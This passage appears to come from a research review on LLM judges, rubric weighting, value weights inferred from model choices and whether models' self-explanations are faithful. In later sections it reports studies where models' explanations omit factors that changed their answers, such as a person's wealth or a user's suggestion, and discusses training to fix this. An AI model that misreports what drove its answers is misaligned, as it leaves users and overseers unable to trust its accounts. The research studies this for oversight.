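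One such factor is the numbering of the scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels while keeping their definitions, then converted the scores back. If judges relied only on the definitions, reversing the numbers would change the scores no more than repeating the same task does. In none of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark did reversal change the scores less than repetition, and in many it changed them more, by widely varying amounts.

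Human graders disagree in similar places. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam essay in which three examiners and three language models all noticed the same missing citation. One examiner gave the essay a low mark, two gave it a high mark and the models gave it a middle one. The grading rules didn't say which band such an answer belonged in, so all six could cite the same rules and the same fact for different grades.

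### Concrete checks and a fixed rule

A rubric can explain verdicts much better if its checks are concrete and a fixed rule combines them. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had language models grade security reports on invented computer systems. The researchers had planted the flaws, so they knew which reports were correct. Each check required a yes-or-no answer, and a report had to pass every check.

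Three judges, all Claude models, each passed 96% to 100% of the correct reports when they used a hand-written set of six checks. They passed only 0% to 4% when they used twelve checks written by a language model, mostly because those checks required things the task had not asked for, such as advice on fixing the problems. The choice of rubric therefore mattered far more than the choice of judge, though judges from different developers might differ more. But when the judges used a general five-point scale and only a 5 counted as a pass, they passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the correct reports.

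For one generated rubric, allowing a single failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, with the judge's answers unchanged. An explanation that lists the checks but not the rule for combining them would be the same in both cases.

The strict rule also allows exact attribution. If a report fails several checks, each failed check has an equal Shapley value, such as 1/3 each for three. As with the alarm that either signal can sound, these scores don't mean that removing one check would change the verdict. Asgari and colleagues therefore also count the flawed reports that only one check catches, which would pass without it.

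### Setting the weights

If a rubric needs weights, someone has to choose them. The usual score is

s = Σ wₖvₖ

where vₖ is 1 if the reply meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, point out that equal weights can reward a wrong answer. In their example, a reply that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

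Their method prompts a language model to choose the more important of two criteria, for every pair and in both orders. The chosen criterion should have α times the weight of the other, where the researchers set α. The method then finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, it prompts the model to reconsider them. Compared with equal weights, the fitted weights raised agreement with preference labels by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on six benchmarks.

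The model only ranks the criteria by importance, so the size of the weights depends on α. Suppose the France rubric has three criteria, and correctness ranks above the heading and the closing, which rank equally. If α is 2, the weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two replies tie. If α is 3, the weights are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and the correct reply wins. Yang and colleagues found that overall accuracy stayed about the same once α was at least 2, so agreement with people's preferences can't be used to tell which set of weights is right. The weights describe how the program computes its score, but not how the people who supplied the preferences decided.

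Explicit weights can also be incomplete, for example when they are given as ranges instead of exact values. Pan and colleagues required each of four criteria to have between 20% and 40% of the total weight, which settled another 2.5% of the comparisons in a large set of human judgments. These new verdicts contradicted people's overall choices 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts that didn't depend on this range. An auditor could see which verdicts depended on it and check those first.

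Simply naming the important criteria in a prompt gives less control. *JudgeProfile* took the six attributes that best predicted a set of reference verdicts and gave them to four judges as a rubric. All four became more accurate, and the inferred weights of three moved closer to the target weights. The inferred weights of the fourth, Qwen3.5-4B, moved further away, although its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.8%. With the rubric, a weighted sum of the original attributes also predicted all four judges' choices less well. Better verdicts under a rubric are therefore not evidence that a judge has adopted the intended weights.

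### Explanations of human grades

Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, asked whether human tutors' explanations match how they reach their grades. Ten tutors marked 100 school essays on ten criteria and cited passages as evidence. The researchers then used these records to reconstruct a score for each essay. Removing an important criterion, such as description, lowered this score by about 25% on average, while removing cited passages hardly changed it. The researchers suggest that tutors may choose passages after deciding on a mark, to justify it.

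The formula makes that result almost inevitable. If a tutor awards three of four marks for plot and cites three passages, each passage gets a value of 0.75, and the formula averages these values, so deleting one passage leaves the average at 0.75. The tutor's actual grade also stays fixed, and Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't causal. Tutors may well justify their marks after the fact, but to find out, a researcher would have to change the essays and have tutors grade them again.

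### Models trained on principles

Unlike a rubric, the principles in Constitutional AI shape the model during training and needn't appear in the prompt. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested which principles such a model follows. They trained two versions of a small model based on Llama 3 8B, one with 58 principles from an early Anthropic constitution and the other with only 15 of those. Both versions and the original model answered 300 prompts about potentially harmful topics. For each principle, another language model then chose between a trained version's answer and the original model's.

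If training made no difference, the trained model would win about half the time. With all 58 principles, it won 62.7% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62.0% on caution about medical advice, but only 24.7% on putting humanity first. Its average was 45.5%, so by this measure it followed the constitution slightly less well than before training. Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that the models did well on principles about what to avoid and badly on positive, abstract ones. The pattern has exceptions, including the lowest score, 23.3%, which was for a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity. The scores also depend on a single small model as the judge, so they are subject to the uncertainty about executors.

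The second version shows why compliance is weak evidence of a principle's influence. Its 15 principles didn't include the one about medical advice, yet it won 63.3% of comparisons on that principle, about the same as the version trained on it. Other principles that encourage caution may have had the same effect. The second version was trained on the principle about putting humanity first, but won only 24.3% of comparisons on it. To measure what one principle contributes, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it.

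Compliance with a principle is even weaker evidence of its weight. If an assistant never has to give up anything else to be polite, its perfect record on a politeness principle is consistent with any positive weight, just as the choice of a reply that was both safer and more helpful was. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that principles in any constitution will conflict, and leave how to balance them to future work.

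## Weights inferred from a model's choices

Researchers can estimate a principle's weight by setting up many cases in which following it means giving something else up, recording the model's choices, and finding the weights that best account for them. Psychologists did this with people long before anyone tried it on language models. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgement*, used clinicians' judgements to estimate how much weight they gave to different facts about a patient. A paramorph is a mineral whose crystal structure has changed while its chemical composition has stayed the same, and Hoffman used the term to warn that a formula can match a clinician's judgements without working as the clinician does.

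### From choices to weights

VALUEPRISM, by Chandak and colleagues, consists of 50 clinical dilemmas and a method for fitting weights to the answers. In one dilemma, a psychiatric emergency, holding the patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. If the alternative has the opposite effect on each value, the difference Δ between the two options is +2 on the first two values and −2 on the other two. With weights of 0.5 for beneficence, 0.5 for nonmaleficence, 0.3 for autonomy and 0.2 for justice, the weighted sum in their formula is 1, so the probability of recommending the hold is 73%. A logistic regression estimates the weights that make the recorded choices most likely.

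Chandak and colleagues then convert the weights to percentages:

share of v = exp(wᵥ/T) / Σ exp(wᵤ/T), with the sum over all four values u

Here wᵥ is the fitted weight of value v. The researchers set T to 0.262 because that setting best recovered the known weights of 500 simulated decision-makers. The percentages are not proportional to the weights. GPT-5.2's percentages for beneficence and autonomy differ by a factor of 11, but their fitted weights differ by only about 0.63.

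The conversion also makes consistent decision-makers look more single-minded. Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give the top value a share of 41%. Someone with the same priorities who chooses more consistently might have weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which would raise the top value's share to 56%.

### Models and physicians

GPT-5.2 drafted the dilemmas, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. In January 2026, twelve models answered each of the remaining 50 dilemmas ten times. Twenty-five US physicians answered each dilemma once. The table gives some of the resulting profiles, including one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers tested in July.

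| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

A statistical test rejected equal weights for 10 of the 12 models and for 11 of the 25 individual physicians. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the test treats a model's ten answers to a dilemma as independent decisions even when they are identical. That makes the evidence against equal weights look stronger for models than it is.

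Four models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) differed more from the pooled physicians than 95% of individual physicians differed from their colleagues. These models gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the weight, while individual physicians gave it between 16.7% and 81.3%. Each profile describes one version of a model. GPT-5.6 Sol's usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in only 6 of the 50 dilemmas, but those differences doubled autonomy's share and brought it just inside the physicians' range.

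On the typical dilemma, 11 of the 12 models made the same recommendation all ten times. The physicians were much more divided. In 24 dilemmas, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models' written answers still discussed both sides, mentioning on average 86% of the values at stake. A patient who read one might think the decision was close, even though the model would almost always have recommended the same thing.

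Chandak and colleagues also changed the dilemmas themselves and retested three models. Rewording the value-laden passages changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when they asked again without changing anything. Reversing the meaning of those passages, for example so that a patient wanted the other treatment, changed 23%. The models were therefore responding to the facts behind the labels. To confirm the weights, the researchers would still have to use them to predict which decisions each reversal should change, and then check those predictions.

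### Changing the labels

The weights also depend on who decides which values each option promotes or violates. Eight physicians relabelled the dilemmas without seeing the original labels, and agreed with each other only 59% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether an option affected a value at all, rather than whether the option promoted or violated that value.

The researchers replaced an original mark only where a clear majority chose a different one, which changed 38 of the 400 marks, fewer than a tenth. They then refitted the weights to the same decisions. The full ranking of the four values changed for 10 of the 12 models, and the top value changed for 6.

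The order of the models by distance from the physicians was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the old order and the new. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still the closest, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest away. This is probably because a wrong mark distorts the physicians' and the models' profiles in similar ways. An auditor can therefore rely more on a ranking of models by their distance from physicians than on a finding that a model puts beneficence first.

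The physicians' profile also depends on the fitting method. When the researchers fitted all the models and physicians together, autonomy's share for physicians rose from 43.7% to 55.8%, and four more models had at least an 85% probability of falling outside the physicians' range.

### Different weights, identical choices

Even with perfect labels, a model's choices may not reveal its weights. Suppose a model compares two replies on safety, honesty and helpfulness, and the replies differ by −1, 0 or 1 on each. A model that gives these principles weights of 4, 2 and 1 will make the same choices as one that gives them weights of 100, 2 and 1. Both will also make the same choices as a model that has no weights and picks the safer reply, considering honesty only if the replies tie on safety, and helpfulness only if they tie on both.

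| Reply A's lead on safety, honesty, helpfulness | Weights 4:2:1 | Weights 100:2:1 | Strict order |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, −1 | A wins by 1 | A wins by 97 | A wins on safety |
| +1, 0, −1 | A wins by 3 | A wins by 99 | A wins on safety |
| 0, +1, −1 | A wins by 1 | A wins by 1 | A wins on honesty |

The three models agree on every possible pair. Since 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1, the lower principles combined can never outweigh a higher one. An analyst therefore can't tell from any number of error-free choices whether safety counts four times as much as helpfulness or a hundred times, or whether, as in the third model, there is no such ratio.

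Larger differences between the replies can help tell the models apart. If A is one point better on safety, two points worse on honesty and one point worse on helpfulness, the 4:2:1 model picks B and the other two pick A. VALUEPRISM allows differences of up to two points, so it can include cases like this. But within that limit, a model with weights of 9, 3 and 1 would still make the same choices as one that follows a strict order.

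Logistic regression fails when some set of weights predicts every choice correctly. Doubling all of those weights always makes the recorded choices more likely, so no finite set of weights fits best, as UCLA's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression* explains. A penalty on large weights gives a finite answer, but the penalty then partly determines the ratio between the weights.

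A correction designed for this problem hardly changed the VALUEPRISM profiles, so no set of weights seems to have fitted the models' choices perfectly. But the models rarely changed their answers when asked again. Much of what the regression treats as random error must therefore come from details of the dilemmas that the four marks leave out.

### What inconsistent choices add

A model's errors can reveal the size of its weights if it makes them more often when the options are close. Under the logistic formula, the 4:2:1 model would pick A in the first row of the table 73% of the time, while the 100:2:1 model would pick it practically every time. A model that followed the strict order but made a random slip in 10% of cases would pick A 90% of the time in every row. The three models would be easy to tell apart.

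This works only if the analyst is right about how errors arise. The strict-order model makes errors equally often whatever the margin, so fitting the logistic formula to its choices would produce weights that it doesn't have.

There is also no way to separate larger weights from greater consistency. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and errors together. For a single choice between two options, their model amounts to

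p = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−β Σ wᵥΔᵥ)) + ε/2

where β is how closely choices follow the weighted sum and ε is the chance of choosing at random. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves p unchanged. The researchers therefore fix the total size of the weights and interpret only their relative size.

For games with several rounds, they add terms for short-sighted planning, discounting the future and repeating the previous move. A player who puts little into a shared fund may not care about the other player, or may have failed to think ahead. A method that ignores planning could mistake a short-sighted player for a selfish one.

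Abels and colleagues inferred weights from the choices of three open models. The models played three games in which their own earnings could conflict with a partner's earnings, equality or the environment. They also completed 15 simpler choice tasks, most of them established tests from behavioural economics. Weights fitted to the simple tasks didn't consistently predict choices in the games, but weights fitted to one game did help predict choices in the others. Weights that help predict a model's choices in similar situations can therefore still be a poor guide to its choices in different ones.

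### Choices that fit no ranking

A regression returns weights even when a model's choices contradict each other. If a model judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than disrespect, and disrespect worse than disloyalty, no fixed weights could produce all three judgements.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for such contradictions. They showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven moral principles, and asked which was worse. They repeated all 21 pairings of the principles at six levels of severity and with the two descriptions in either order. This produced 60 sets of choices, and they tested each set against three assumptions about errors:

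- **One ranking, followed at least half the time:** 36 of the 60 sets fitted.
- **One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time:** 8 sets fitted, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.
- **Several rankings, with the model drawing one at random for each choice:** 13 sets fitted.

Treating a model's inconsistent choices as errors in following a single ranking can give the opposite result from treating them as a mixture of rankings. Suppose a model picks X over Y 60% of the time, and does the same for Y over Z and Z over X. These choices fit a mixture of rankings but not a single ranking with errors. If the model always picks X over Y and Y over Z, but picks X over Z only half the time, its choices fit a single ranking with errors but not a mixture.

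Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed either the ranking or the contradictions that prevented a ranking in 26 of 30 comparisons. Differences in severity can't explain this, because the descriptions stayed the same. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, averaging produced a ranking that appeared in none of the individual sets.

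The five models answered without reasoning first, so reasoning might make their choices more orderly. But the order in which options appear could also affect the results from VALUEPRISM. Its designers randomised the order of the two recommendations only once, when they built each dilemma, so a model saw the same order all ten times. A model that gave the same answer every time may therefore still have been influenced by the position of the recommendations.

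### Weights and context

Fitting a single set of weights also means assuming that a principle counts equally in every situation. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then varied the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing the strangers at risk with the decision-maker's family. Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

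This doesn't prove that the weights changed. Spelling out the benefits may instead have increased the difference between the options. Turning hostages into family may have introduced loyalty, which the original dilemma didn't involve, without changing its weight. To show that a weight had changed, researchers would have to fit the weights separately in each context, using options that differ by the same amounts. Still, predictions based only on the original dilemmas would have underestimated how often the models broke the rules in the new ones.

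Models' priorities also differ between abstract questions and concrete conflicts. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten human values, then 1,440 questions that set those values against each other. All ten models ranked benevolence and tradition higher in the conflicts than in the questionnaire, while nine ranked power and conformity lower. When told to decide immediately and warned that delay would be disastrous, all ten gave security higher priority. Assigning a model a role, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist, moved its priorities in the expected direction in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value.

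These scores are GPT-4o's ratings of how strongly each answer expressed a value, not weights inferred from choices, so some of the shifts may be in how the models argued rather than in what they would choose. Chandak and colleagues did infer weights from choices, but they didn't test whether the weights change with clinical circumstances. Fitting separate weights for emergencies and routine care, for example, would leave fewer dilemmas for each set, and the ranking from all 50 already depends on a few dozen disputed marks.

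## Weights that models report about their own decisions

Researchers can ask a model for its weights in one prompt instead of inferring them from its choices across many carefully designed cases. But a language model is trained on many accounts of how people buy homes or treat patients, so it can produce a believable list of weights without using any information about how it made its own decisions. To test whether its reports use such information, researchers need decisions whose weights nobody could guess.

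### Planted preferences

Plunkett and colleagues met this requirement by planting weights in models. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was buying a condo, and Thor a refrigerator. For each character, the two options always differed on the same five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights.

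The researchers estimated the learned weights from 50 new choices per character. These weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers presented similar pairs of options and asked for the weight of each attribute instead of a choice. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

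The models couldn't have used common sense to guess the weights, because the weights were random. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models also couldn't work out their preferences from their own choices, since no conversation contained both a choice and a report. However, the training might have left some of the models' original, sensible preferences in place, and the models could have guessed those. To check this, the researchers asked the original models the same questions. The original models' answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights that the fine-tuned models had learned.

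A correlation of 0.54 still falls well short of an accurate list of weights. If weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between −100 and 100, a report that gets every direction right but gives every attribute the same importance has a correlation of 0.87 with them. The models could therefore have reached 0.54 by often reporting correctly what a character liked and disliked, with little accuracy about how much. Someone who wants to know whether a model gives safety four times the weight of helpfulness needs the sizes too. But 50 choices give only rough estimates of five weights, and errors in those estimates lower the correlation, so the reports may be somewhat more accurate than a correlation of 0.54 suggests.

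Training models on accurate reports of their weights made their later reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation the paper cites for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. The training also improved reports about choices made for 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had never learned and had to imagine (for example, which of two cereals Jean Valjean would like). For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

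The result for new characters is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense again helps in guessing the weights. A model that chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean relies on general knowledge about people, which would help anyone guess its weights. Part of the gain may also come from learning to use the scale, for example by giving a disliked attribute a negative number. The researchers didn't test whether the training helps models report on anything besides how they weigh attributes.

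Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the input. But they note, as Plunkett and colleagues do, that the models may be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing a decision as they make it. Learning Macbeth's choices may have taught a model both to pick high ceilings and, separately, to say that Macbeth likes them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses the same kind of planted weights and examines the network's internals to investigate whether the process behind the choice also produces the report.

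### Naming the attribute that mattered most

Unless researchers have trained specific preferences into a chatbot, they have to infer its preferences before they can check its reports. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni gave four models, with and without reasoning, choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety, and was better than the other on at least one. The model had to pick an option and name the most important attribute for that choice.

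Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices. The regressions correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighs all attributes equally, so the models did follow fairly stable priorities. But the attribute that a model named as its main driver matched the one inferred from the regression only 61.0% of the time. The match rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with reasoning. The models weren't naming attributes at random, since when the researchers replaced one attribute with the thickness of the border on the drug's label, the models named it in only about 0.2% of cases.

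The 39% mismatch rate may overstate how often the models misreport their reasons, because the inferred driver is itself an estimate. If the regression predicts drug A but the model picks drug B, the inferred driver is an attribute that favours A, so a model that correctly names its reason for picking B can't match it. Since 19.6% of the predictions were wrong, even a model that always named its reasons correctly could have matched the inferred driver only about 80% of the time.

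Some of the disagreement comes from close decisions. For this part of the analysis, Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the choice the model made. The named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes contributed most nearly equally, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the clearest driver. However, some of the agreement is easy to achieve. If every combination of levels is equally likely, then in about a quarter of the pairs each option is better on exactly one attribute, so anyone who sees the choice can name the only attribute in its favour.

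A more direct check is to hide an attribute and see whether the choice changes. Freedman and Toni did this for three combinations of model and theme, and examined the 314 cases where the named attribute and the inferred driver differed. Hiding the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while hiding the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. When they instead set the attribute to medium for both options, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%. The regression identified an influential attribute more often than the model did. Some of the choices would have changed anyway, because across all the models, two runs of the same problem, often with the options or attributes in a different order, led to different choices about 27% of the time.

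Some models may also confuse an attribute's weight with its contribution. In separate conversations, Freedman and Toni asked the models to score how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1. If two drugs are equally safe, safety can't have decided between them and should score 0. In three of the model settings, attributes on which the options were equal received a positive score in 87% to 89% of cases, with an average score of about 0.3. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B made this mistake without reasoning but almost never with it. Overall, the highest-scoring attribute matched the inferred driver 61.3% of the time, so asking for a full set of scores worked no better than asking for one attribute.

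### What explanations leave out

Both experiments used short lists of attributes, and the models had no obvious reason to avoid naming any of them. Real questions often contain facts that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a person's wealth or sex. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whether models mention such facts when they do affect the answer.

In their method, GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question to remove one of them or, when the question compares two people, to swap it between them. The model under test then answers each version 50 times and explains its answers. Each concept gets two numbers:

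effect = average over the edits of KL(answers after the edit ‖ answers before it)

citation rate = share of explanations that present the concept as an influence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero if they are the same. The model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between effect and citation rate across the question's concepts. Since each question has only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that pools information across questions.

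They applied the method to 30 deliberately ambiguous questions about social stereotypes and 30 questions from medical licensing exams. The table gives the average faithfulness, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

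The least advanced model scored highest on both, but the intervals overlap so much that this may be chance. Individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The rich man is double-checking the oven temperature, and the low-income man is asking for help with measurements. GPT-4o had to say which of them is generally incompetent, and it almost always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered the model's training against stereotyping, but its explanations attributed the answer only to the question's ambiguity.

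GPT-3.5's explanations omitted a bias on the same question. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth so that the man asking for help was rich, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick him, but its explanations still didn't mention wealth. Across the dataset, GPT-3.5's explanations omitted social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, while GPT-4o's more often omitted the effect of safety training. GPT-3.5's higher score therefore doesn't make its explanations safer to rely on.

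The medical explanations had similar gaps. For a question about a teenager who collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always cited her vital signs and refusal of treatment but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept.

The method can also mark a truthful explanation as unfaithful. If either of two symptoms is enough for a diagnosis, removing one doesn't change the diagnosis, yet a doctor could rightly cite both. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once. But this problem can't explain the bake-sale result, because there the explanations left out a concept that had a large effect.

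### Whether a suggestion changed the answer

Newer models also leave out important influences. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions, and added a remark from the user suggesting an answer. The model had to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none".

To find out whether the suggestion mattered, the researchers asked the same question four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was included, but at most once in the four runs without it. They counted it as not influential if the model rejected the suggested answer even with the suggestion, or gave that answer in at least three of the four runs without it. They didn't score the cases in between.

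A model can make two kinds of error. An *omission* is a failure to mention a suggestion that changed the answer. A *false attribution* credits a suggestion that made no difference. The overall score is

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2

A model scores 0.50 if it always credits the user, never credits the user, or guesses. The table gives results for five of the eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions.

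| Model | Credits an influential suggestion | Credits one that made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |

All eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine credited an influential suggestion in at most 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini omitted influential suggestions far less often, but it credited the user nearly as often when the suggestion made no difference, so its statements are weak evidence of what mattered. The scores may make these failures seem more common than they are in practice, because frontier models rarely followed a wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions were influential in 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of questions about misconceptions, depending on the model.

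Models are also poor at predicting how new information would change their answers. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested ten models that can read both text and images. They gave each model only part of the input, such as a film's plot without its poster, and asked what it would answer if it had the full input. They then supplied the missing part. In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, the answer changed more often than the model had predicted. The median rate of change was 70.1% on the film genre task, while the median predicted rate was below 10% on every task.

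Some of this gap comes from an instruction in the prompt for the models to repeat their current answer if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that instruction for two of the models raised the median predicted rate for films from 10.3% to 32.0%.

### Training models to acknowledge influence

Zhou and colleagues also developed a training method called CREDIT, which gets its labels from the model's own behaviour. For each training question, the researchers compare the model's answers with and without the supplied information. They correct the final line of the model's response accordingly, leave the rest unchanged, and fine-tune the model on the result. On a test set of 105 questions, this raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines among the examples for one of these models, its score stayed at 0.50,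 so the improvement came from the correct labels and not just from practice in writing the line.

The trained models' lead over the frontier models is smaller than these figures suggest, because the frontier models answered different questions. On the same 1,708 questions as the frontier models, three of the trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81. A simple rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion scores 0.76 to 0.89 across the tests, although it requires no self-knowledge. Cases where the answer matches are harder, because the rule credits the user in all of them. In those cases, the three trained models scored 0.69 to 0.75 on the larger set, compared with 0.50 to 0.66 for the frontier models.

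Training on only one type of information made the models worse at reporting the influence of others. After training on user suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Every correct line in its training either named the user's suggestion or was "none", and the model seems to have learned those two lines instead of learning to report influence in general. In a separate check, it wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases where a search result had changed its answer.

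Training on suggestions, passages, search results and another AI's answers together raised the model's score on search results to 0.84. It also raised scores on two types of information that weren't in the training, from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers placed in a tag before the question and from 0.68 to 0.79 for suggestions from self-described experts. The score for notes in the system prompt hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.63.

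A model can also learn to recognise an influence when asked about it without learning to mention it in its explanations. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a random word or a hint, such as a teacher's opinion, into questions. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their decision. On new questions of the same kind, the correlation between the models' answers and the truth rose from about 0.1 or less to between 0.54 and 0.66. When the researchers asked these models to explain their decisions, the models still failed to mention the influences.

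Cheah and colleagues then rewarded the models for mentioning an insertion if, and only if, it had influenced them. For random words, the correlation between mention and influence rose to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. Little of the improvement carried over from words to hints or from hints to words. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap within a single response. They trained a model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, and it scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in the final line that the user reads.

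The labels in both studies describe how the model behaved before training. Training can change that behaviour, so a model could learn to describe how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this doesn't have to happen. They trained Qwen3-8B to describe how its answer would change without a hint or other cue, and penalised it for departing from its original behaviour. Its behaviour still shifted slightly. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

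### Why the results differ

The encouraging and discouraging results differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Plunkett and colleagues asked models for general weights and averaged ten answers, while Zhou and colleagues asked about the cause of a single answer. A model may correctly report that Macbeth likes high ceilings and still be unable to identify whether ceiling height determined a particular purchase.

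The factors also differed in how acceptable they are as reasons. Ceiling height is a respectable reason for buying a condo, but a user's guess is a poor reason for choosing an answer to a trivia question, and a person's wealth is no reason to call them incompetent. Training may discourage models from citing poor reasons, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Mayne and colleagues looked at predictions of people's income, they found that explanations were more often misleading when education or occupation changed, while changes in sex, race or age made little difference.

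Their measure is how much a model's explanations help five other models predict its answers, and explanations can score well on it for things that the other tests don't measure. For 18 models answering questions about health, business and ethics, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that other model was stronger. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. An explanation that correctly describes five influences and omits a sixth can still improve predictions on average, but it would fail a test like Zhou and colleagues', which checks only for the sixth.

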